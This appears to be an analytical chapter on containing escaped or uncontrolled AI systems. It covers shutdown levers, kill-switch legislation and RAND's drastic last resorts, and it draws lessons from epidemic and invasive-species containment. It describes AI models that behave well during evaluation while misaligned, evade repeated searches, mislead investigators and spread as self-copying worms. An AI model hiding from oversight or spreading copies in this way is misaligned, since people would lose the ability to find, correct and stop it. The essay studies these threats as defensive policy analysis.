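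Like any pause, the wait gives up more progress the faster research could otherwise go. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a company that waited 90 days would lose 810 days' worth of progress at the old rate. Companies would therefore have the strongest reason to cheat when the wait was most useful, and inspectors would need to see what a model was doing inside the company. The wait could also use up much of the American companies' lead, since the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind.

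A misaligned model could behave well for 90 days. The wait would then help only if evaluators used it to look for problems the model was hiding.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Large companies sometimes support rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, but a wait that applied only to the most advanced models would mainly affect companies like Amodei's own.

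### Economic levers and the price of dependence

#### Chips, money and liability

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have nevertheless stayed within months of the best public models. Smuggling, stockpiles, Chinese-made chips and distillation may all have helped, and nobody knows how close they would be without the restrictions. Chip controls can slow a developer over several years, but they can't stop a system that is already running, because installed chips keep working. If a company that had been doubling its computing power every year lost its supply of new chips, six months later it would still have about 71% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

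Investors and lenders can refuse to pay for new data centres, but the existing ones would keep running, and an AI that earned its own money might not need theirs.

Insurers could act a little earlier. A port or hospital might be unwilling to rely on a system that no insurer would cover. But insurers set prices from past losses, and they have no record of large losses from uncontrolled AI. They would also usually wait until a policy came up for renewal to change its terms.

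Liability is useful mainly before harm occurs, by making carelessness more expensive, since court cases can take years. The threat is also limited, because a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that in court, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage.

#### Why later shutdowns need stronger evidence

Customers can leave a company overnight if they have an alternative. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its other models and its competitors' models stayed available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations could have come to depend on it. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a system that hospitals had used for two years.

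A rough formula shows how the price changes:

> cost of a shutdown = daily output that depends on the AI × days until people can replace it

Both terms tend to grow as organisations adopt AI and people lose the skills it replaced.

The table uses an economy about the size of America's, which produces roughly $80 billion a day. The other numbers are invented. The table assumes that a shutdown would certainly prevent a $1 trillion disaster, and that all output that depends on the AI would stop until people replaced the AI. The last column gives the probability of disaster above which a shutdown is worth its cost.

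| Case | Output that depends on the AI | Days to replace it | Cost of a shutdown | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after release | 0.1% | 2 | $0.16 billion | 0.016% |
| After years of use | 20% | 60 | $960 billion | 96% |
| After years of use, with a practised fallback | 20% | 6 | $96 billion | 9.6% |

In the first case, a government could reasonably act on a slight suspicion, but in the second it would need to be almost certain, which it rarely would be before the damage was done. A threat to everyone's lives would justify acting on much weaker evidence, but leaders would still hesitate to close hospitals for a threat that might not be real.

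The third row shows how much a fallback helps, because the economy uses AI as heavily as in the second row but people have practised working without it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating decisions to AI is not enough to cause disempowerment while people can still replace the AI and institutions can still take the decisions back.

### Physical levers

An AI needs electricity, computers and network connections. Staff can turn off the machines in a data centre within minutes. A grid operator can also cut power to the building, but backup generators often keep it running for a day or more, and some data centres have their own power plants.

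Closing chip factories would work more slowly, because it would limit an AI's growth but leave every existing chip running. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could halt production by closing a small number of sites. Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, goes further and lets two governments destroy each other's new data centres.

These levers are easiest to use while the AI runs in only a few known places. Powerful systems run on many computers at once, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) warns that there is "no single plug to pull".

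In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect, and most of the country was offline for about five days. This shows that a state can isolate its own network quickly when it has authority over a few large providers. It is much weaker evidence that the whole internet could be shut down, because thousands of organisations in different countries would have to cooperate.

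#### RAND's last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2025), examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice once a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened people on a huge scale. It considers three measures with global reach and leaves out local ones, such as cutting power to particular data centres.

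The most destructive lever is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them, with gaps between explosions while the atmosphere recovered. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse about tenfold, so data centres might survive while the power grid failed. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Even if they didn't, people might lose the computers, power and telephones they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI.

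Shutting down the global internet would be less violent but still very harmful, since hospitals, banks and power companies rely on it. One method would be to disable the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them based in the United States, run these servers. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly.

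Another method would be to make the largest network companies stop announcing routes for data, but many of them are outside the United States. Cutting cables would be harder still. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private networks would remain. These methods might slow the AI's spread, but none would remove existing copies, which people would have to hunt for without the internet.

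The third option is to release other AI programs. Some would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others would hunt for it and delete it. Vermeer considers this relatively promising, partly because governments could give the hunters whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But a hunter able to defeat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

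Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. A less capable AI than the one imagined in the study might be easier to stop, but the study gives little reason to rely on a drastic last resort in the late phases. If countries agreed beforehand on how to isolate networks and data centres, they could take many smaller actions together in a crisis. A government that started negotiating after the AI had spread would mostly be left with the dangerous options.

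### The danger of emergency powers, and of having none

Governments can misuse the power to shut down dangerous AI by using it on harmless systems. Egypt's government disconnected its citizens from the internet to weaken a protest. In the United States, the administration was already in dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude when it issued the June order. In August, a federal court in California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company by designating it a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law in September, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). These events don't prove that the June order was retaliation, but they give companies reason to fear that a government might use shutdown powers to punish them.

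A kill switch could also do harm if someone used it by mistake. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), argues that a mandatory kill switch would itself cause disaster. An attacker who gained access to one could turn off services that people relied on. The AI Kill Switch Act reduces this risk somewhat by leaving the switch with the company, and it tells DHS to consider backup systems and the danger to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. The risk would still grow as more services came to depend on the same few models.

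A government that refuses to create an emergency power can still intervene using other laws. In June, officials had no law designed for the purpose, so they used an export law to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5. They did not publish a standard of evidence or give the company a chance to respond first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, said the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the necessary experts, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to the order but repeats the company's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

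The AI Kill Switch Act would be an improvement, though it protects companies only weakly. A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If DHS didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no expiry date for the order.

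Acting first and reviewing afterwards makes sense in an emergency, because a dangerous system could do great harm during a long hearing. A better law would make the order lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge renewed it. That would limit the harm from a mistaken or malicious order and still leave time to investigate. The law should also require stronger evidence for shutting down a system that keeps hospitals running than for pausing a model released three days ago. That would give governments a good reason to use the power early, when a mistaken order would do little harm.

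### The five kinds of lever in each phase

The table assumes that people have noticed the problem. In the disempowerment phase, every lever has gone by definition, but for different reasons.

| Lever | Deployment | Entrenchment | Resource consolidation | Disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Working: the developer controls the machines | Costly: stopping known copies disrupts services, and hidden copies keep running | Doubtful: many copies run on machines the developer doesn't control | Gone: developers control none of the systems that matter |
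| Corporate | Working: executives can pause a project within hours, if they are willing | Costly: the company can't do its work without the AI | Doubtful: the AI needs the company less and less | Gone: the company's decisions no longer affect the AI |
| Legal | Working: companies usually obey, as Anthropic did in June | Costly: a withdrawal order can halt essential services | Doubtful: an order binds companies, not independent copies | Gone: nobody can enforce an order |
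| Economic | Working, but slowly: the developer still needs customers, chips and money | Costly: customers have no good substitute | Doubtful: the AI has its own money and computing power | Gone: the AI needs nothing that people could withhold |
| Physical | Working: staff can switch off known machines within minutes | Costly: essential services use the same data centres and networks | Costly: people may still control the power supply, but cutting it widely would do enormous harm | Gone: people can no longer cut off what the AI needs |

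## Containment windows in epidemics and biological invasions

Most of the methods developers and governments can use to restrain AI become less effective once copies are running on machines they don't control. Nobody has yet had to track down such copies around the world, but doctors and ecologists have spent more than a century trying to stop diseases, weeds and pests that multiply on their own. They have records of when containment worked and when it came too late, and models of how much worse a delay makes the outcome. AI systems differ from viruses and weeds in several important ways, so only some of these lessons apply.

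### How outbreaks die out by chance

Epidemiologists measure how well a disease spreads by its reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If *R* is above 1, the number of cases tends to grow, and if it is below 1, the outbreak eventually ends. To bring *R* down to 1, people have to prevent a fraction 1 − 1/*R* of infections, which is half of them if *R* is 2 and two-thirds if *R* is 3.

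An outbreak can end by luck even when *R* is above 1, because the first few patients may happen to infect nobody. In a simple model, each patient infects others at a steady rate until a random moment of recovery. The number of people each patient infects then follows a geometric distribution, and the chance of infecting exactly *m* people is:

> (1 / (1 + *R*)) × (*R* / (1 + *R*))<sup>*m*</sup>

Let *q* be the chance that an outbreak starting from one patient dies out. If that patient infects *m* people, the outbreaks that all *m* of them start must die out too, which has probability *q*<sup>*m*</sup>. Adding up the possibilities for every value of *m* gives:

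> *q* = 1 / (1 + *R* − *Rq*)

When *R* is above 1, the solution is *q* = 1/*R*. If there are already *n* patients, all *n* lines of infection have to die out, so:

> chance that the outbreak dies out = (1/*R*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| *R* | 1 case | 5 cases | 10 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 13% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.4% | 0.002% |

At an *R* of 2, an outbreak with a single case dies out without intervention half the time. Once there are ten cases, containment depends almost entirely on the response.

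Researchers used this formula during the West African Ebola epidemic to estimate the risk of sustained spread in Nigeria (Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe, 2020, *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?*). The formula assumes that plenty of people are left to infect and that each line of infection spreads independently of the others.

Real diseases also spread less evenly than the geometric model assumes. *Superspreading events in the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* cites studies in Israel and Hong Kong in which 10–20% of COVID-19 cases caused most of the infections. When a few people cause most infections, the typical patient infects nobody, so an outbreak is more likely to die out early. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes the geometric distribution as one member of a family of distributions that can also represent this uneven spread. With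 spread as uneven as in the 2003 SARS outbreak and an *R* of 2, an outbreak would die out about 84% of the time if it started from one case and about 17% of the time if it started from ten. Uneven spread therefore lengthens the period in which an outbreak might die out by chance, though one superspreader can end that period in an evening.

A patient recovers or dies within weeks, whereas a copy of an AI model can keep running until somebody removes it. For escaped copies, *R* therefore depends directly on the people hunting them:

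> *R* = new copies that each copy makes per day × days until people remove it

Suppose each copy makes a new one every five days. If people remove the average copy after four days, *R* is 0.8 and the copies eventually die out. If it takes them ten days, *R* is 2 and the copies multiply. Removing copies a little faster can thus decide whether the effort succeeds.

### Stopping influenza at its source

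In 2005, health officials feared that the H5N1 bird flu virus would begin to spread easily between people in Southeast Asia. Two research teams used computer simulations to work out whether a quick response could stop a pandemic where it began.

*Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2005) simulated 85 million people in Thailand and the surrounding border areas, including their households, schools and workplaces. Each simulation began with one infected person in the countryside. At an *R* of 1.5 and with no response, most cases stayed near that person for the first 30 days. The epidemic spread across the country between days 60 and 90 and peaked around day 150. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that containment had to work before the disease went nationwide, so the window closed two or three months before the epidemic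 peaked.

In the simplest response, health workers gave antiviral drugs to everyone in the same household, school or workplace as a patient. If they started after 20 cases, this reliably contained the virus only when its *R* was 1.25 or lower. Giving the drugs to everyone within five kilometres of a patient, two days after the patient fell ill, could contain a virus with an *R* of 1.5, and took two million courses on average. Adding school closures, workplace closures and limits on travel could contain a virus with an *R* of 1.9, though Ferguson and colleagues still considered containment unlikely above 1.8. When the combined measures worked, they typically contained the outbreak before doctors had detected 200 cases.

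Gathering evidence would use up part of the window. Doctors might have to find at least ten cases to be sure the virus had become more infectious, and by the time anyone acted there could easily be 20 or 30. Responders also wouldn't know *R* yet, so Ferguson and colleagues advised them to assume it was as high as in past pandemics.

The second model, by Ira Longini and colleagues, covered 500,000 people in a rural area, according to CIDRAP's *Two studies model containment strategies for pandemic flu*. Antiviral drugs alone usually contained viruses with an *R* below 1.6. The drugs became less effective if health workers started using them 28 days or more after finding the first case, by which time there were 85 cases on average. If people had already received a vaccine, even one poorly matched to the virus, most combinations of measures still worked fairly well after 56 days and almost 900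 cases. The vaccine alone wouldn't have stopped the pandemic, but it at least doubled the time available for the other measures.

CIDRAP quotes an expert who warned governments not to relax because of these results. The next influenza pandemic, which began in North America in 2009, justified this caution. By the time laboratories identified the virus in April, travellers had already carried it to several countries, and within days the World Health Organization said that containment was no longer feasible. The simulations may have been right about what a fast response could do, but there was no opportunity to test one.

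In Ferguson and colleagues' simulations, even an unsuccessful response could delay wide spread by a month or more, which would give vaccine makers a head start. They also found that a policy restricted to one country was much less likely to succeed if the first cases appeared near a border. An AI system's copies can cross borders more easily than a sick traveller, so one country acting alone would have the same trouble wherever the first copy appeared.

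### Why spread before symptoms closes the window

Doctors usually find infected people because those people feel ill. If a disease spreads before symptoms appear, patients have already infected others by the time anyone isolates them.

Suppose that health workers isolate every patient perfectly from the moment symptoms appear, but do nothing about people who still feel well. If a share *θ* of infections happens before symptoms, then:

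> remaining *R* = *θ* × original *R*

If the original *R* is 2.5 and *θ* is 15%, the remaining *R* is about 0.4 and the outbreak ends. If *θ* is 40%, the remaining *R* is 1.0, so even perfect isolation would only just stop the outbreak from growing.

The viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 are closely related, but people contained SARS in 2003 and failed to contain COVID-19, mainly because people with SARS did most of their infecting after they became ill. Hospitals and health workers could therefore end the SARS outbreak by isolating patients and following up their contacts, and it was over within months, after about 8,000 known cases. Later studies of COVID-19 often estimated that around 40% of transmission happened before the infecting person had symptoms, and some infected people never had any. *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020) lists smallpox as another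 success for isolation and contact tracing, and influenza as a disease for which they probably don't work.

In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues used simulations in February 2020, when most countries still had few cases, to estimate the effect of such differences. They ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted an outbreak as controlled if nobody became infected between weeks 12 and 16 and the total stayed below 5,000 cases. In their main scenario, the outbreak started with 20 patients, *R* was 2.5, and 15% of infections happened before symptoms. Health workers traced 80% of each patient's contacts and isolated them as soon as they fell ill. Isolating patients whom tracing had missed took about four days on average.

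| Assumptions | Outbreaks controlled |
|---|---|
| Main case | 89% |
| Isolation of missed patients takes nine days instead of four | 31% |
| 10% of infected people never have symptoms | 37% |

Isolating patients five days later reduced the chance of control by almost two-thirds, and a small share of undetectable infections reduced it by more than half. Hellewell and colleagues assumed that isolation always worked once it began and that every patient with symptoms eventually came forward, so a real health service would probably have done worse. It might also have run out of staff to trace contacts. Many of the controlled outbreaks peaked at up to 100 new patients a week, and if each patient had 20 contacts, staff would have had to find 2,000 people a week.

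Contact tracing helps most if health workers can quarantine contacts before they become infectious. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a review of 32 studies, concludes that health workers have two or three days after a patient's symptoms begin to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts. This estimate comes mainly from models. The review rated the evidence from real outbreaks as very uncertain, because places that traced contacts well usually took other measures at the same time.

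#### One to three weeks

China controlled its first wave of COVID-19 without a vaccine, which let researchers estimate the effect of an earlier or later response. Lai and colleagues (2020) simulated the spread between 340 Chinese cities, using mobile phone movements to estimate travel. They put the total at about 114,000 cases by the end of February, then reran the simulation with the whole response starting earlier or later.

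| When China acted | Change in the number of cases |
|---|---|
| Three weeks earlier | 95% fewer |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% fewer |
| One week earlier | 66% fewer |
| One week later | 3 times as many |
| Two weeks later | 7 times as many |
| Three weeks later | 18 times as many |

These figures are consistent with cases doubling roughly every five days. They depend on the model and can't show that officials could have acted three weeks earlier, when they knew much less about the virus. NCRC's *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a review from Johns Hopkins University, emphasises that even a week made a difference. It adds that travel restrictions came too late to have much effect on the total number of cases, whereas finding and isolating patients quickly prevented the most cases. Some measures can therefore still work after a delay that makes others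 ineffective.

### The invasion curve

Ecologists face a slower version of the same problem when people bring a plant or animal to a new place and it starts to spread. They often draw its progress as an S-shaped curve, with time along the bottom and the area it occupies up the side. The best response changes along the curve:

1. Prevention: before the species arrives, officials ban its sale or inspect cargo for it.
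2. Eradication: while it occupies a few small sites, teams try to remove every individual.
3. Containment: once there are too many to remove, they try to keep the species out of new areas.
4. Long-term management: when it has spread almost everywhere, they protect the places that matter most, such as a reservoir or the nesting site of a rare bird.

A species may stay on the early, nearly flat part of the curve for years. The public often notices it only when eradication is no longer realistic. Many governments therefore pay people to look for new arrivals and remove them at once, an approach called early detection and rapid response. California's agriculture secretary, quoted in a guide to this approach by the California Invasive Plant Council (Cal-IPC, 2020), regards it as a main part of the state's defences against pests.

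The later stages of the curve are also relevant to AI. If people could no longer remove every copy of a dangerous system, they might still keep it out of power stations or, failing that, protect a few essential hospitals. These measures wouldn't restore full control, but they could preserve the means to regain it later. Anyone who asks only whether a loss of control is reversible could overlook these options.

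#### Most of the window closes in the first hectare

The best-known figures on eradication come from Rejmánek and Pitcairn, who in 2002 reviewed California's attempts to remove 18 species of weed. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises their results by the area the weeds had spread over. The last row gives their view of larger infestations.

| Area | Attempts that succeeded |
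|---|---|
| Up to about 1 hectare | Almost all |
| 1–100 hectares | About 30% |
| 100–1,000 hectares | About 25% |
| Over 1,000 hectares | Success unlikely, because of the cost |

The chance of success against a weed infestation falls steeply just above one hectare, a little more than the size of a football pitch, then hardly changes as the infestation grows a hundredfold. A team that finds a weed on two hectares has already lost most of the advantage of finding it early, although the infestation would still look small to a passing driver.

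Eradication success may fall more steeply among large infestations than the recorded rates suggest, because agencies can't afford to attack every large infestation and may choose the ones that look easiest to remove. California's programme also dealt mainly with agricultural weeds, and other ecologists expect eradication to be harder in natural areas.

EPPO's *When are eradication campaigns successful?* (2012) describes a statistical study of 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. The researchers tested the reaction time, the extent of the infestation, how much biologists knew about the species, and whether the campaign took place on an island. Only the extent was clearly related to success. Delay probably makes eradication harder by letting the species spread, so a long delay matters less for a species that spreads slowly. For AI, this suggests that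 the number of copies and the variety of places they run would be a better guide to the remaining containment window than the number of days since the escape.

Removing the last few plants can take far longer than removing the rest, because seeds survive in the soil. For two weeds in Australia, researchers calculated that eradication would take at least 22 or 23 years. Based on how the programmes had performed, they expected it to take an average of 62 years for one weed and 248 for the other. *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, which covers 111 programmes, says that eradication "is often prescribed but seldom achieved". A response plan to clear an AI's copies in a few weeks might therefore need to include years of checking afterwards.

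### The same alga on two coasts

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a bright green alga that was popular with aquarium owners because it is attractive and hardy. In 1984, a biologist found about a square metre of it growing below the oceanographic museum in Monaco. One diver could have removed it in an afternoon. Five years later it covered about a hectare, and scientists spent much of the following decade arguing about where it had come from and how much harm it did. By the end of 2000, it had spread over roughly 13,000 hectares along the coasts of six countries, far too much to eradicate.

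In June of the same year, divers checking eelgrass in a lagoon near San Diego noticed an unfamiliar plant, which turned out to be the same strain. Biologists recognised it quickly because of what had happened in the Mediterranean, and the US government had already banned it. Treatment began 17 days after the discovery, when the patches totalled less than a hectare. Workers covered them with tarpaulins and put chlorine underneath, and divers kept searching for several years. In 2006, officials declared the alga eradicated from California, after a campaign that had cost about $7 million.

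This is almost a natural experiment, because the organism was the same and the main difference was how people responded. California's task was also simpler, since a lagoon is easier to search than an open coast. But the coast doesn't explain why nobody removed the first patch in Monaco in 1984, when it covered one square metre. The patch looked harmless, and nobody had the job of removing it. People missed both the Mediterranean window, which lasted about five years, and the much shorter one for an influenza pandemic.

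The alga has since retreated from much of the Mediterranean coast, although no campaign against it succeeded, and biologists haven't settled why. Invasions sometimes reverse on their own, but no government could have planned on it.

California's success also depended on the earlier failure in the Mediterranean. Without that example, the divers might have ignored the plant and officials might have waited for proof that it was harmful. Similarly, people may react much faster to the second serious escape of an AI system than to the first, provided they are still able to.

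### What carries over to AI

Several writers have compared AI with invasive species. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports on a study of "evolvable" AI, meaning systems that could copy themselves and change as they spread. The researchers worry that these systems would compete with people for energy and computing power, perhaps long before any AI could match humans at every task. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone have a more modest worry about abandoned delivery robots and self-driving taxis. They compare these machines with the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into the Florida Everglades, and ask what regulators could learn from the laws on pythons.

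The clearest lesson for AI is about growth during a delay, because the same arithmetic applies to anything whose copies make more copies, intelligent or not. In all these cases, waiting for certainty makes containment harder, because the evidence gets stronger mainly as the problem grows.

Early detection matters for the same reason, since it lets people act while simple measures still work. In the 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents exchanged messages for 14 days before anyone is known to have noticed, a period comparable to the time before an infection causes symptoms. Hellewell and colleagues' results suggest that a small undetectable group can undo an otherwise excellent response. A company that monitors 90% of its agents may therefore get much less than 90% of the benefit of monitoring them all, particularly if the unmonitored agents can pass on what they have learned to the others.

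Deciding beforehand who may act is the third lesson that carries over to AI. Ferguson and colleagues wanted drugs to reach whole neighbourhoods within 48 hours, which would be impossible if officials first had to find the money and settle who was in charge. In 1999, biologists found an invasive mussel in a 12.5-hectare bay in Darwin, Australia, probably within six months of its arrival. Officials quickly closed the bay and treated the water with bleach and copper sulphate, and the mussel did not return. They accepted serious harm to one small place to prevent much greater harm along the coast, and shutting down a data centre on suspicion would be a similar choice.

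Such readiness costs money even if nothing happens. According to Thompson and colleagues, the UK spent £424 million between 2006 and 2013 on a stockpile of about 40 million units of antiviral drugs. It used 2.4 million of them, and critics called the purchase a waste. It would be fairer to judge the stockpile by the risk it covered when officials bought it, but politicians who pay for AI shutdown drills are likely to face the same complaint.

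### Where the comparison fails

#### Hiding on purpose

Seeds in the soil and incubating viruses can go undetected, but they don't respond to being searched for, so repeated searches are informative. Suppose a survey has a 50% chance of finding a surviving plant. If the plant is there, the chance that five independent surveys all miss it is only 3%, so a team that finds nothing five times can be fairly confident that no plant survives.

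An AI system might learn how the surveys work. If it can evade a survey once, it can probably evade the same survey again, so investigators would learn little more from five clean results than from one. They would have to change their methods between surveys and keep some methods secret. Matias and Zhang warn that models trained by reinforcement learning have incentives to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this problem.

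#### Adapting to the response

Diseases also adapt. Ferguson and colleagues couldn't say how much drug resistance would weaken their plan. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* applies the mathematics of extinction to diseases that evolve. If *R* stays constant below 1, an outbreak that starts with one case averages 1/(1 − *R*) cases, including the first. That is two cases at an *R* of 0.5 and 20 at an *R* of 0.95. Each case gives the disease another chance to evolve into something that spreads better, so holding *R* only just below 1 is risky.

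Evolution depends on random changes and usually needs many generations, whereas an AI system can work out why an attempt failed and try something else the same day. According to TechRadar's article, AI systems could also share a successful trick across their whole population at once, while each organism has to evolve its own solution. Bacteria do pass some genes to one another, but much less efficiently. Responders may therefore be unable to reuse a method that fails to remove every copy the first time.

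#### Copying at network speed

The fastest computer worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another, spread faster than any disease and leave people no time to respond. In 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. A worm that uses AI can be much slower, because it has to work out how to enter each machine.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment they ran 15 times at the University of Toronto. In each run, they released a worm powered by an openly available AI model on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days. By the end, copies were running on an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest chains of copying reached seven generations. The worm reached about half the machines within five days, according to CyberInsider's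 *Researchers built AI worm that can adapt to infect diverse devices*.

That is about three new machines a day. The number grew by a roughly steady amount each day at first, then slowed because the remaining machines were harder to enter. An epidemic with plenty of people left to infect would have accelerated. If escaped AI systems spread at a steady pace, a delay would matter far less than the doubling calculations imply. At three machines a day, a 23-day response would leave about 70 copies to find. But the network was small and soon began to run out of easy targets, so the experiment can't show whether growth would stay steady on a network of a million machines.

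The worm's speed isn't a forecast either. Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one weakness and installed no active defences, both of which helped the worm. They also ran the AI on a shared pool of powerful processors, which may have made it spread faster than it could have by itself. But they used a fairly small model from 2025, and better models would probably need fewer attempts. Nobody was trying to remove the copies, so the study measures how fast the worm spread but not how quickly defenders would have to act.

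#### Hosts that want to keep it

People who catch influenza want to get better, and most will cooperate with a doctor for at least a few days. An organisation that depends on an AI system may instead hide its use from inspectors or argue that its own copy is safe.

Invasive species are a better comparison here, because people often want them too. Shops sold *Caulerpa* and pythons, and many garden plants have become weeds. Officials have to find the species and also persuade owners to give them up. But a gardener who gives up a favourite plant loses far less than a hospital that gives up the system its doctors rely on. Neither epidemics nor invasions offer a good parallel for gradual disempowerment, in which AI systems do exactly what their owners want and more and more owners can no longer do without them.

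#### A cure that everyone can get at once

A developer that runs every copy of a model on its own computers has an advantage over people fighting an epidemic, because it can change or withdraw all the copies within hours. A vaccine takes months to make and has to reach each person separately. Software companies can also fix the weakness that a worm exploits and send the fix to every customer.

Guan and colleagues say such repairs have been enough to interrupt earlier worms, which carried a fixed set of attacks. An AI-driven worm could look for another way in, so defenders would have to fix many weaknesses, not just the last one it used. They would also have to install the repairs. In 2017, Microsoft published a repair about two months before the WannaCry worm exploited the weakness, but WannaCry still encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.
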